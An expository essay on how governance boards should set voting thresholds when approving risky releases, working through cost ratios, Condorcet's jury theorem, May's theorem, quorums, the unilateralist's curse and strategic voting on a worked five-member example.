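# Majority voting on risky decisions in governance boards

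## What a board is choosing when it votes on a risk

Many organisations leave the decision to go ahead with something dangerous to a small group. Directors approve a chemical plant, a panel of doctors advises on a new drug, or a safety committee at an AI company clears or blocks a model. The members look at the evidence, usually disagree to some extent, and vote. Researchers study how the votes of people with partial knowledge and their own views of the stakes become one decision, and how good that decision is likely to be. This work goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, applied the new theory of probability to group decisions. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have since added to it.

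In the simplest case, a board can either release something risky, which means letting it go ahead, or hold it, which means keeping it back. The thing is either safe or dangerous, and nobody on the board knows which. The board can therefore make two mistakes, a wrong release of something dangerous or a wrong hold on something safe. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, a survey of the economic theory, use the statistical terms type I error for wrongly accepting a change and type II error for wrongly rejecting it. Their example is a company board voting on a merger, which may rush into a bad deal or miss a very good one. Wrong holds are easier to overlook, since a board that never releases a thing may never learn that it was safe.

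How much safety a board should ask for depends on how the two errors compare. Li and Suen set the cost of a correct choice at zero, and once they do, all that matters about a member's preferences is the cost ratio: how many times worse a wrong release is than a wrong hold. Call the ratio *c*, and let *p* be the probability of danger. Counted in units of one wrong hold, releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *c* and holding an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Someone who wants the lower expected cost releases when

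*p* × *c* < 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* < 1 / (1 + *c*).

With a cost ratio of 1, that person releases whenever the probability of danger is below 50%. The cutoff falls to 1 in 11, about 9%, with a ratio of 10, and to 1% with a ratio of 99. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that is a cost ratio of 10 for criminal verdicts.

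### A board of five

Suppose a board of five must decide whether to release a system or hold it back. Before anyone examines it, all five agree that there is a 1 in 5 chance it is dangerous. Each member then examines it separately and gets a private signal that the others do not see. The signal is either "clean" or "alarm", and it is right 70% of the time, whether the system is dangerous or safe. Given the true state of the system, the five signals are independent, so one member's wrong signal does not make another's more likely. The example does not fix how bad it is to release a dangerous system relative to holding back a safe one, because real boards differ on this.

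Out of 100 such systems, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. A given member would get a clean reading on 6 of the dangerous ones and 56 of the safe ones, so the probability of danger after a clean reading is 6 in 62. The member would get an alarm on the other 14 dangerous systems and 24 safe ones, so the probability of danger after an alarm is 14 in 38, and the system is still more likely to be safe than dangerous.

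| What one member has seen | Probability of danger | That member favours release if the cost ratio is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 4 |
| A clean signal | 9.7% | 9.3 |
| An alarm | 36.8% | 1.7 |

The set-up makes the board look better than it should in two ways. It assumes that the five members' signals are independent, though they may all have read the same test report. It also gives each signal only two possible readings, so a yes-or-no vote can convey everything a member knows. In Li and Suen's model, signals vary in strength, so a vote shows which way a member leans but not how strongly.

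The set-up also limits what the board can learn. Even if all five signals come up clean, the probability of danger only drops to about 0.36%. A board that thinks a wrong release is more than about 277 times as bad as a wrong hold should therefore hold whatever its members find, so voting is no use to it until it gets better tests.

### Why members disagree

Members may disagree only because they have seen different evidence. If all five put the cost ratio at 3, each would release below a 25% chance of danger. A member with a clean signal would then want to release and a colleague with an alarm would want to hold, although they care about the same things. If the two share their evidence, their signals cancel, the probability returns to 20%, and both favour release. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives the examples of central bankers who all want long-run growth but disagree about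 whether to raise or lower interest rates, and directors who all want profit but back different candidates for chief executive. In such cases one answer is better than the other by every member's own standards, and the board's task is to find it by pooling what its members know.

Members may also disagree about how bad each error is. Suppose one member has a cost ratio of 3, another has a ratio of 10, and both see all five signals. With four or five clean signals, the probability of danger is below 2% and both want to release. With two or fewer, it is at least 36.8% and both want to hold. With exactly three, it is 9.7%, so the first member, whose cutoff is 25%, wants to release, and the second, whose cutoff is 9.1%, wants to hold. This happens about 27% of the time, and the two have no more test information to share. Li, Rosen and Suen, in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, call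 this range of evidence the "disagreement zone" and use its size to measure how far two members differ. Outside it, the evidence is strong enough for both to agree, so members with quite different values can still gain a good deal from sharing information.

A difference in starting beliefs has the same effect on votes as a difference in cost ratio. In Li and Suen's model, a member's leaning is one number, the starting odds of danger multiplied by the cost ratio. Someone who begins with a 1 in 3 chance of danger, which is odds of ½, and a cost ratio of 5 has a leaning of ½ × 5 = 2.5. Someone who begins with a 1 in 5 chance, which is odds of ¼, and a cost ratio of 10 has the same leaning, ¼ × 10 = 2.5. Given the same evidence, the two will always prefer the same decision, so no one could tell them apart by their votes. The cause of a member's leaning still matters to a chair who hopes to bring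 members closer together, because the track record of earlier systems may change a starting belief but probably will not change a view about how much harm is tolerable.

It is harder to say where tolerance of risk fits. Some people will take $50 for certain over a coin toss for $100 or nothing, even though the two are worth the same on average. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, explains this by saying that each further dollar is worth less to a cautious person, so a loss of ten million hurts more than ten times as much as a loss of one million. In this theory, tolerance of risk is already part of the cost ratio. Two directors may agree that a wrong release would cost ten times as many dollars as a wrong hold, and one may still have a ratio of 10 and the other a ratio of 25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022)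 lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, and some rival theories treat a person's attitude to gambling as separate from both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes.

On either account, more testing will not remove the difference. A board also cannot simply average its members' attitudes to risk. *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020) starts from two plausible requirements: a group of more cautious people should be more cautious, and a group should prefer one gamble to another if all its members do. It proves that the group must then rank gambles exactly as one of its members does, so long as the members' rankings of riskless outcomes stay fixed.

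A board whose members differ only in evidence needs to find out what is true. If members differ in cost ratio or tolerance of risk, they have a conflict to settle by compromise, by a rule agreed in advance, or by giving someone the last word. Most real boards have both problems, and the conflict makes it harder to find out what is true. Li and colleagues describe a hiring committee in which each professor leans towards candidates from their own field. Each has a reason to overstate the case for a favourite, so the others discount what they hear and push back the other way. Members of a safety board who know each other's leanings face the same temptation when they report on a test.

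### Counting the votes

Boards differ in which votes they count toward a majority. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, distinguishes simple majority rule, which requires more votes for than against and ignores abstentions, from absolute majority rule, which requires more than half of the whole membership. If two of the five members abstain and the rest vote 2–1 for release, the motion passes under simple majority rule and fails under absolute majority rule.

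A supermajority is any required share above a simple majority, such as two thirds. Unanimity requires every voting member to agree, so each member has a veto. When everyone votes, simple majority, supermajority and unanimity are all k-of-n rules, meaning that release needs at least *k* votes from *n* members. On a board of five, simple majority is 3-of-5 and unanimity is 5-of-5. Two thirds, three quarters and 80% all come to 4-of-5, so the choice between such fractions may make no difference on a small board. The best value of *k* depends on the cost ratio and on how good the members' evidence is.

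Every such rule needs a default, which is what happens if no proposal gets the votes it needs. The default is normally hold for a new product and release for a system already in use, which keeps running until somebody stops it. Suppose three members of a five-person board think a system is too dangerous, two think it is safe, and any change to the status quo needs four votes. A new system would be held, but with the same opinions a system already in use would keep running, because the three who want to withdraw it are one vote short. Ties raise the same issue when an absence leaves an even number of voters. Miller notes two common remedies, which are to let the status quo stand or to give the chair a casting vote.

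A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, given how the others voted. Under a 4-of-5 rule for release, a member is pivotal exactly when three of the other four vote to release. A member votes sincerely when they follow their own evidence and preferences and ignore how others vote. They vote strategically when they choose the vote that gives the best result, given how they expect others to vote.

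A sincere vote does not always reflect the member's evidence. Suppose all five members have a cost ratio of 15, so each would release only if the chance of danger were below 6.25%. One clean signal leaves the chance at 9.7%, so a sincere member who sees one votes to hold. If all five signals are clean, the board holds unanimously, even though the signals together put the chance of danger at about 0.36% and any member who saw all five would release. Strategic voting can arise here without any conflict of interest. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that even when all members want the better option chosen, it may not be rational for each to vote sincerely when the others do.

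### May's theorem

Simple majority has a special standing among these rules when there are only two options. The American mathematician Kenneth May gave the reason in a short proof, which May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, published in the journal *Econometrica*. In the modern statement of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a voting rule satisfies the following four conditions if and only if it is majority rule:

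- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity.** Only the number of votes on each side matters, and it makes no difference who cast them.
- **Neutrality.** If every member switched sides, the result would switch too.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If a member moves towards an option that was winning, it still wins, and if the options were tied, that option now wins.

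For a board of five, the argument starts from anonymity, which makes the result depend only on the count. Suppose a 3–2 vote for release led to hold or a tie. By neutrality, a 3–2 vote for hold would then lead to release or a tie. If one of the three members voting for hold switched to release, positive responsiveness would make the result release. But the count would then be 3–2 for release, which contradicts the assumption. So three votes are enough to release, and further votes for release cannot undo it. The same reasoning with the options exchanged shows that three votes are enough to hold.

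May's conditions concern fairness between voters and between options. They don't cover evidence, the probability of danger or the harm mistakes could cause, so the theorem doesn't show that the majority is right. They also don't allow for some members having more at stake than others. If the aim is the greatest total satisfaction, majority rule achieves it when everyone's stake is equal. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes are unequal, each vote should be weighted in proportion to the voter's stake.

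Neutrality, the condition that a voting rule treat both options alike, is doubtful for a board whose decisions can be dangerous. A rule that requires 4 of 5 votes to release, with hold as the default, deliberately violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that this may be justified where there is a presumption in favour of one option, such as the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. Such a presumption seems reasonable when a wrong release would do much more harm than a wrong hold, but the case for it is not conclusive, because members can already take that difference into account when they vote. If members already vote to hold at a 10% chance of danger, also requiring four votes to release may count the same caution twice.

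The theorem also assumes only two options, and many boards have a third, such as release to a few selected users. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, point out that with more than two options, many rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. They add a fourth condition, that removing an unchosen option should leave the choice unchanged. When one option beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, the only rule that meets all four conditions chooses that option. But there may be no such option, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

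## How many votes a release should need

The best-known argument for deciding by vote is Condorcet's jury theorem. Take two options, one of them correct, and an odd number *n* of voters. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and the votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

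where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* voters out of *n*. Condorcet's result is that this probability rises with *n* and approaches 1.

In the board of five, each member's signal is right 70% of the time. If members vote to release after a clean signal and to hold after an alarm, exactly three of them are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0% and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Under the same rule, the majority is right 78.4% of the time in a board of three and 92.2% in a board of eleven.

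The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth, and explains why real votes rarely behave that way. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but the same test report may still mislead several of them. In a model that allows for this, adding members still helps, but the quality of the evidence limits how reliable the board can become.

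The theorem also treats a wrong release and a wrong hold as equally bad. Even if they are, a simple majority is not the best rule for this board. Four systems in five are safe, so a board that released everything without a test would be right 80% of the time. A board that required two votes out of five for release would be right 88.1% of the time. Requiring three votes is better only when a wrong release is at least 1.7 times as bad as a wrong hold.

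### From the cost ratio to a number of votes

The best threshold depends on how dangerous the system probably is after each possible count of signals. The odds of danger start at ¼. A clean signal multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, and an alarm multiplies them by 7/3, so only the surplus of one kind of signal over the other matters. With *k* clean signals out of *n*, the odds of danger are

prior odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*n* − 2*k*).

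Releasing has the lower expected cost when these odds multiplied by the cost ratio come to less than 1. Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives the rule: release if

*k* > *n*/2 + ln(prior odds of danger × cost ratio) / (2 ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))).

The first term is half the board, and the second adjusts it for the stakes and for what the board believed before testing. A cost ratio of 4 offsets the prior odds of ¼, so the adjustment is zero and the board needs three votes. A ratio of 20 gives 3.45, which means four votes, and a ratio of 100 gives 4.40, which means all five. A ratio of 1,000 is well above the limit of 277 and gives 5.76, more votes than the board has.

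| Votes needed out of 5 | Share of dangerous systems released | Share of safe systems held | Best when the cost ratio is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 0.2% | 0.06 and 0.3 |
| 2 | 47.2% | 3.1% | 0.3 and 1.7 |
| 3 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 1.7 and 9.3 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 47.2% | 9.3 and 51 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83.2% | 51 and 277 |

Suppose a wrong release is as bad as 20 wrong holds, and a five-member board judges 100 systems, 20 of which are dangerous. If a release needs three votes, the board wrongly releases 3.3 systems and wrongly holds 13.0 on average, which is as bad as 78 wrong holds. That is hardly better than holding all 100 systems, which would mean 80 wrong holds. If a release needs four votes, the board wrongly releases 0.6 systems and wrongly holds 37.7, equivalent to 50 wrong holds. Requiring all five votes raises the total to 68.

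Economists worked out formulas of this kind in the 1980s. In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) derived the best special majority from the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in committees that screen investment projects.

The formula works only if each vote reveals the member's signal, which Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, call informative voting. Sincere members vote this way only when the cost ratio is between 1.7 and 9.3, the same range in which three votes is the best threshold. At a ratio of 20, they would always vote to hold, and a 4-of-5 rule would never release anything. The chair of such a board should ask members what their examinations showed rather than whether they favour release, because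 the threshold already accounts for the cost ratio.

Some members may vote strategically instead. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich proved that, among people with the same aims, the best number of votes to require is the same however many of them vote strategically. The proof depends on each signal having only two possible values, and they give a counterexample in which one member can also receive a third, weaker signal.

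Because only the surplus of clean signals matters, a fixed fraction such as two thirds represents different levels of caution on boards of different sizes. With a ratio of 20, a board of five needs a 4–1 vote (80%), a board of eleven needs 7–4 (64%), and a board of 101 needs only 52–49, provided the signals are independent.

A board can also set the threshold by choosing a standard of proof. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, put the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 95%. Requiring 95% confidence that a release is safe is equivalent to using a cost ratio of 19. On the example board, three clean signals fall short of that standard and four meet it, so release would need four votes.

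### When one vote is enough

Few boards would adopt a 1-of-5 rule on purpose, but a similar rule applies wherever any one of several people can go ahead alone. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have released rabbits before him. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for all, and the more people there are, the more likely at least one of them has badly overestimated the benefits.

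In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of an action and go ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value *V* plus an independent random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, the chance that somebody acts is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose a release has a true value of −1. The people deciding are not selfish or biased, but the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person would do so is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. If the same five people took a majority vote, they would go ahead only about 3% of the time.

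A unanimity rule creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. On the example board, a 5-of-5 rule holds back 83.2% of safe systems, which is also the share of dangerous systems that a 1-of-5 rule releases.

One remedy is for people to be more cautious when more others could act. If true values are as likely to be negative as positive and are typically about as large as the errors in people's estimates, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. People don't need to communicate to do this, but they do need to know how many others could act and how large the errors typically are. A cruder remedy is to let one arbitrarily chosen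 person decide, such as the tallest. On the example board, that would cut the share of dangerous systems released from 83.2% to 30%, but it would ignore the other four members' signals.

Their most practical proposal is a majority vote among all those able to act. The vote follows the median estimate, so one extreme opinion cannot decide the outcome, and majority voting is already accepted in many other settings. In their five-person calculation, the result comes close to what people who knew the true value would achieve. This is a strong argument for requiring three votes rather than one, but it does not settle the choice between three and four, because the calculation treats gains and losses of the same size alike. The threshold formula shows when a board should be stricter.

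It is also unclear who should vote. Some people may lack the means to act only because they thought the project dangerous and never developed them, so leaving these people out tilts the vote towards going ahead. Someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote.

Another objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and officials with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Neither reply shows that conformity would have been better in the past, and Bostrom and colleagues claim only a presumption in its favour.

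### Simple majority or more

The jury theorem and the threshold formula assume that members want the same thing. When interests conflict, the classic argument for simple majority comes from the political scientist Douglas Rae, who asked in 1969 which rule a person should choose before knowing which side they will be on. Suppose each of five members is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others. A 3-of-5 rule gives any one member the result they want 68.8% of the time, a 4-of-5 rule 62.5% and unanimity 53.1%. Simple majority does better because, when three members want release and two do not, it satisfies three people, while a stricter rule satisfies two. Michael Taylor and others later generalised the result.

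*The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) compares voting rules when people care about the outcome to different degrees. It assumes that neither option is favoured in advance and that no voter is special. If people's preferences are independent, simple majority does at least as well on average as any other rule that treats voters alike and gives them no reason to lie, including rules that let voters report how strongly they feel. Simple majority can lose this advantage when the minority tends to care more. For example, if two people would each lose 1 from a project and a third would gain 3, the majority rejects a project with a net gain of 1.

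Stakes can also differ by side, and the best threshold is then easy to calculate. Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, give it as

*n* × average loss / (average loss + average gain),

rounded up. In a group of five where supporters gain €2 each and opponents lose €5 each, this is 5 × 5/7 = 3.6, so a change should need four votes. The probability of being a loser does not matter, because the vote itself reveals how many losers there are. The probability of danger does matter in the other formula, because there each vote is only a clue to the truth.

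Engelmann and colleagues asked 130 people to choose voting rules for groups of five under 21 different distributions of gains and losses, before they knew their own position. Participants chose stricter rules when the possible losses were larger, but not strict enough. Fewer than half of the choices were the best available, and 73% of participants never proposed a unanimity rule for either option, although such a rule was best in a third of the cases. They also required more votes when losses became more likely, although in theory that is no reason to do so. If people setting rules for a real board make the same mistakes, they will probably choose thresholds too close to simple majority when the possible gains and losses are very unequal. The problem may be worse on a safety board, because many of the people who would be harmed have no vote.

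A higher threshold reduces the harm members can expect from decisions they oppose, but it increases the time and effort needed to reach a decision. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), where the best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two. Under unanimity, each member can hold out for concessions.

*An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) tested this with 17 groups of five, which set their own voting threshold in each of nine rounds. Each group then picked a point on a grid. Members lost money for each vote collected and for the point's distance from their own ideal point. They proposed an average threshold of 2.2 votes when distance was cheap and votes were expensive, and 3.7 when distance was expensive and votes were cheap. Groups that chose lower thresholds earned more. These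 results support the theory about bargaining costs, but members could see what each point would cost them, so the experiment has little bearing on a board that does not know whether a product is dangerous.

Strict rules also cause delay. In a model where new proposals keep arriving until the group accepts one, *On the Optimal Majority Rule* finds that unanimity makes large committees wait too long and that a weak majority accepts poor proposals. The best required share of votes equals the probability that a member gains more than the average from a proposal.

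The case for a supermajority also depends on the default. Goodin and List distinguish an ordinary supermajority rule, which favours the default, from a symmetrical one, under which either option needs the same supermajority. They prove that no rule can treat both options alike, give minorities a veto and reach a decision whenever one side has more votes, so a board has to give up one of these. To illustrate accepting deadlock, they describe a mild drug that the state approves if it is 90% sure the drug works and bans if it is 90% sure the drug does more harm than good. Otherwise, shops may sell it as a folk remedy without official approval. A board could use a similar rule with a limited trial as the fallback, as long as the trial is safe enough.

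### Absent and abstaining members

Absences can lower the number of votes a release needs if the rule counts only members present. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that in a board of ten, a majority is six votes if the rule counts all members. If it counts only those present and seven attend, a majority is four. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, counts members present.

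With the same prior and accuracy as the example board, the two methods give very different results:

| Who votes | Votes needed | Share of dangerous systems released | Share of safe systems held | Best when the cost ratio is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6 | 4.7% | 15.0% | 4 and 22 |
| Seven, majority of those present | 4 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.7 and 9.3 |
| Seven, majority of all members | 6 | 0.4% | 67.1% | 51 and 277 |

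When three members are absent, either the rate of wrong releases nearly triples or the rate of wrong holds more than quadruples. A board can avoid most of this increase by fixing the required margin instead of the number of votes. For a cost ratio of 20, the formula requires at least two more votes for release than against it, however many people attend. A release therefore needs at least 6–4 with ten voters, 5–2 with seven and 4–2 with six.

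Boards usually also set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a natural choice is the number needed for a majority of the board, which is six in a board of ten. If only the votes of those present count, four people could then approve a release. Schuett and colleagues also warn that too high a quorum may bias a board towards inaction. It can even give opponents a veto. If the quorum is eight and six members favour release while four oppose it, the opponents lose when everyone attends. But if three of them stay away, there is no valid vote, and the release is held if that is the default.

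If release needs a fixed number of votes, abstaining has the same effect as voting to hold. If the rule depends on the margin, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that an abstention is equivalent to half a vote on each side. How a board should treat abstentions depends on why members abstain. Schuett and colleagues mention conflicts of interest, lack of information and mild disapproval. The board should leave a member with a conflict of interest out of the count, but mild disapproval may reflect a weak alarm, and the board loses that evidence if it treats the member as absent.

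### When the inputs are uncertain

Members of a real board are unlikely to agree on the cost ratio that the threshold formula needs. Their disagreement has a limited effect on the threshold, because the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio. On the example board, the ratio must be 5.4 times as high to raise the best threshold by one vote. Members who put the ratio at 10, 25 and 50 would all choose four votes. But a member who put it at 5 would want three votes, while one who put it at 500 would hold the release whatever the signals.

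Errors in the prior odds of danger matter in the same way. With a cost ratio of 20, the board needs three votes if one system in 20 is dangerous, four if one in five is, and five if half are.

Members' accuracy is harder to estimate. With the prior still at 1 in 5 and the cost ratio at 20, three votes are enough if members are right 90% of the time. At 80% or 70% the board needs four votes, at 60% it needs all five, and at 55% even a unanimous vote is not enough. Members who overrate their own judgement will therefore set the threshold too low when a wrong release is the greater worry.

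A single accuracy figure may also hide the difference between missing a danger and raising a false alarm. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* notes that Condorcet implicitly assumed the two kinds of error to be equally likely. Suppose a test misses half of the dangerous systems but raises an alarm on only 10% of the safe ones. On the example's mix of systems it is right 82% of the time, more often than the 70% test. But an alarm is much stronger evidence than a clean signal. Four clean signals and one alarm leave a 10.6% chance of danger, compared with 1.9% under the 70% test. With a cost ratio of 20, the board should therefore require all five votes to release a system, even though its test is right more often.

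A board could estimate its accuracy from past decisions. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study this problem for experts whose past answers somebody has checked. They point out that no decision rule is best for every possible level of accuracy. If the board assigns a probability to each level in advance, there is a best rule, and the past answers update those probabilities. But a safety board mostly learns whether a system was safe by releasing it. It can see how often a clean signal was wrong, but to learn how often an alarm was wrong, it would need to test members on systems whose safety somebody else has already established.

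## Why members may vote against their own evidence

The threshold formula assumes that each member votes according to her own evidence. But under many voting rules, a member who wants only the right decision does better by voting against that evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks traced this to the fact that her vote matters only when it changes the outcome. A rational member therefore considers what must be true for that to happen and votes for the decision she would want in that case.

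Suppose the example board puts the cost ratio at 20, so each member wants to release only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The board requires all five votes for release, and one member gets an alarm. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. If any colleague votes to hold, the board holds whatever she does. Her vote matters only if the other four all vote to release.
2. If her colleagues vote according to their signals, that happens only when all four signals are clean.
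3. Four clean signals and her own alarm put the chance of danger at 1.9%.
4. That is below 4.8%, so in the only case where her vote counts, she wants release. She should vote to release, although her alarm taken alone puts the danger at 36.8%.

She doesn't need to know how the others voted, so the argument works in a secret ballot too.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, the same reasoning implies that a member with a clean signal should vote to hold. Her vote is pivotal when the other four split two against two. With her own signal, there are three clean signals and two alarms, which leaves a 9.7% chance of danger, enough to justify holding.

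Under a 4-of-5 rule, her vote is pivotal when exactly three of the other four members vote to release. If her own signal is clean, the chance of danger is 1.9% and she wants to release. If it is an alarm, the chance is 9.7% and she wants to hold. No member can do better by changing only her own vote, so voting by signal is an equilibrium. Austen-Smith and Banks showed more generally that, among equally competent members with the same aims, voting by signal is an equilibrium only if the threshold is the one that would be best if everybody voted that way.

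A sincere member with a cost ratio of 20 always votes to hold, so sincere voting here differs from voting by signal. A member with this ratio follows her own signal only if she also considers how the others vote.

### The example board in equilibrium

The alarmed member's reasoning under unanimity depends on her colleagues voting according to their own signals. If they reasoned as she does and always voted to release, she would learn nothing from their votes, the chance of danger would go back to 36.8%, and she should vote to hold. So neither "always follow the alarm" nor "always ignore it" is stable if every member does it.

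In the symmetric equilibrium, where members with the same signal behave alike, an alarmed member votes to release with some probability *q* that leaves her exactly indifferent. A colleague then votes to release with probability 0.3 + 0.7*q* if the system is dangerous and 0.7 + 0.3*q* if it is safe. She is indifferent when

¼ × 7/3 × ((0.3 + 0.7*q*) / (0.7 + 0.3*q*))^4 × 20 = 1.

The four factors are, in order, the prior odds of danger, the effect of her alarm, the evidence from four votes for release, and the cost ratio. The solution is *q* ≈ 0.15. This describes a board even if no member randomizes deliberately, provided that about one alarmed member in seven votes to release and colleagues cannot predict which one.

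By a similar calculation, members with clean signals vote to release only about 73% of the time under the 3-of-5 rule, while members with alarming signals always vote to hold. The table gives the results when a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong hold. Its last column adds up both errors over 100 systems, using that weighting.

| Votes needed out of 5 | How members vote | Share of dangerous systems released | Share of safe systems held | Total cost in wrong holds |
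|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | By signal | 16.3% | 16.3% | 78 |
| 3 | Strategically | 7.3% | 48.2% | 68 |
| 4 | By signal, which is also strategic | 3.1% | 47.2% | 50 |
| 5 | By signal | 0.24% | 83.2% | 68 |
| 5 | Strategically | 1.1% | 77.2% | 66 |

Strategic voting makes up for part of the loss from a badly chosen threshold, because members become more cautious when three votes are too few and less cautious when five are too many. It recovers only about a third of the loss from the 3-of-5 rule and less than a tenth of the loss from unanimity. Under unanimity it also raises the rate of wrong releases more than fourfold, which is probably the opposite of what a board wants when it gives every member a veto.

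Strategic voting can also lead to a bad outcome. If every member expects the others to vote to hold, no single vote can change the result, so nobody gains by switching. The board then holds every system, at a cost of 80, under any of the three rules.

Strategic voting corrects for a poorly chosen threshold much more completely in very large groups. According to *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023), such groups always reach the decision their majority would choose if fully informed when members vote strategically, but when members vote by signal, they do so only if the threshold suits the mix of signals. A poorly chosen threshold is therefore a greater problem for a board of five than for a large assembly.

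### Unanimity in a growing group

The best-known result about unanimity concerns juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled a jury that can convict only if every juror votes to do so. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, each juror gets an independent signal of the same accuracy, and all vote at once without talking. Each juror wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above some threshold of reasonable doubt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that strategic jurors may convict the innocent more often as the jury gets larger, and that unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. This contradicts the common view that unanimity protects the innocent but lets more of the guilty go.

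A board's decision to release corresponds to a jury's decision to convict. On a board of five, an alarmed member is indifferent between voting for and against release only if the other four votes for release together divide the odds of danger by 35/3, or about 12. On a board of 100, the other 99 votes must also divide the odds by about 12, because her alarm, the prior odds and the cost ratio are the same. A unanimous vote by the other 99 is therefore no better evidence of safety than one by the other four. As the board grows, each vote must carry less evidence, and alarmed members vote to release more often.

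The error rates settle at fixed values. Write *A* for the factor by which the other members' votes multiply the odds of danger, which is

*A* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × prior odds of danger × cost ratio),

where *p* is the accuracy of a signal. As the group grows, the share of dangerous systems it releases approaches *A*^(*p*/(2*p* − 1)), and the share of safe systems it releases approaches *A*^((1 − *p*)/(2*p* − 1)). On the example board *A* is 3/35.

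| Members, all of whom must agree | Share of dangerous systems released | Share of safe systems held |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1% | 77% |
| 11 | 1.3% | 81% |
| No limit | 1.4% | 84% |

When members vote strategically under a unanimity rule, both errors become more likely with each member the board adds. If eleven members each voted according to their own signal, they would release about two dangerous systems in a million, but almost all of the apparent protection from a larger board disappears when they vote strategically instead. By contrast, under any rule that requires a fixed share of votes below 100%, the probability of a mistake goes to zero as the board grows.

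The result depends on how strong the evidence can get. In this model the strongest warning a member can receive is one alarm, which multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) allows signals of any strength. If members are ranked from the most reassuring evidence to the most worrying, a group using a k-of-n rule releases exactly when the *k*-th member's evidence is reassuring enough to meet a common cutoff. The group's decision is therefore the one that member would make knowing that her vote is pivotal. Under unanimity, she is the member with the most worrying evidence. A large group that requires unanimity gets the answer right only if some warnings can be so strong that almost no amount of agreement among the other members could outweigh them.

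That condition seems reasonable for some hazards. An engineer who has found a crack in a pressure vessel will vote to hold no matter how many colleagues approve. It is less plausible when the evidence is ambiguous test scores, and in such cases a veto protects less than it seems to. Di Tillio and colleagues also point out that raising the threshold by one vote, with the same number of members, rarely improves the decision for every purpose. Whether it helps depends on how the board weighs the two errors.

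### Shared aims

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, argued that members with the same aims can do at least as well by voting rationally as by voting according to their own signals. Because they share the same aims, any pattern of votes is equally good or bad for all of them. Take the pattern with the best expected result. If one member could improve on it by changing how she votes, the new pattern would be better for everybody, and the first would not have been the best. The best pattern is therefore an equilibrium. So if voting by signal makes a group more reliable than any one member, some equilibrium is at least as reliable as voting by signal.

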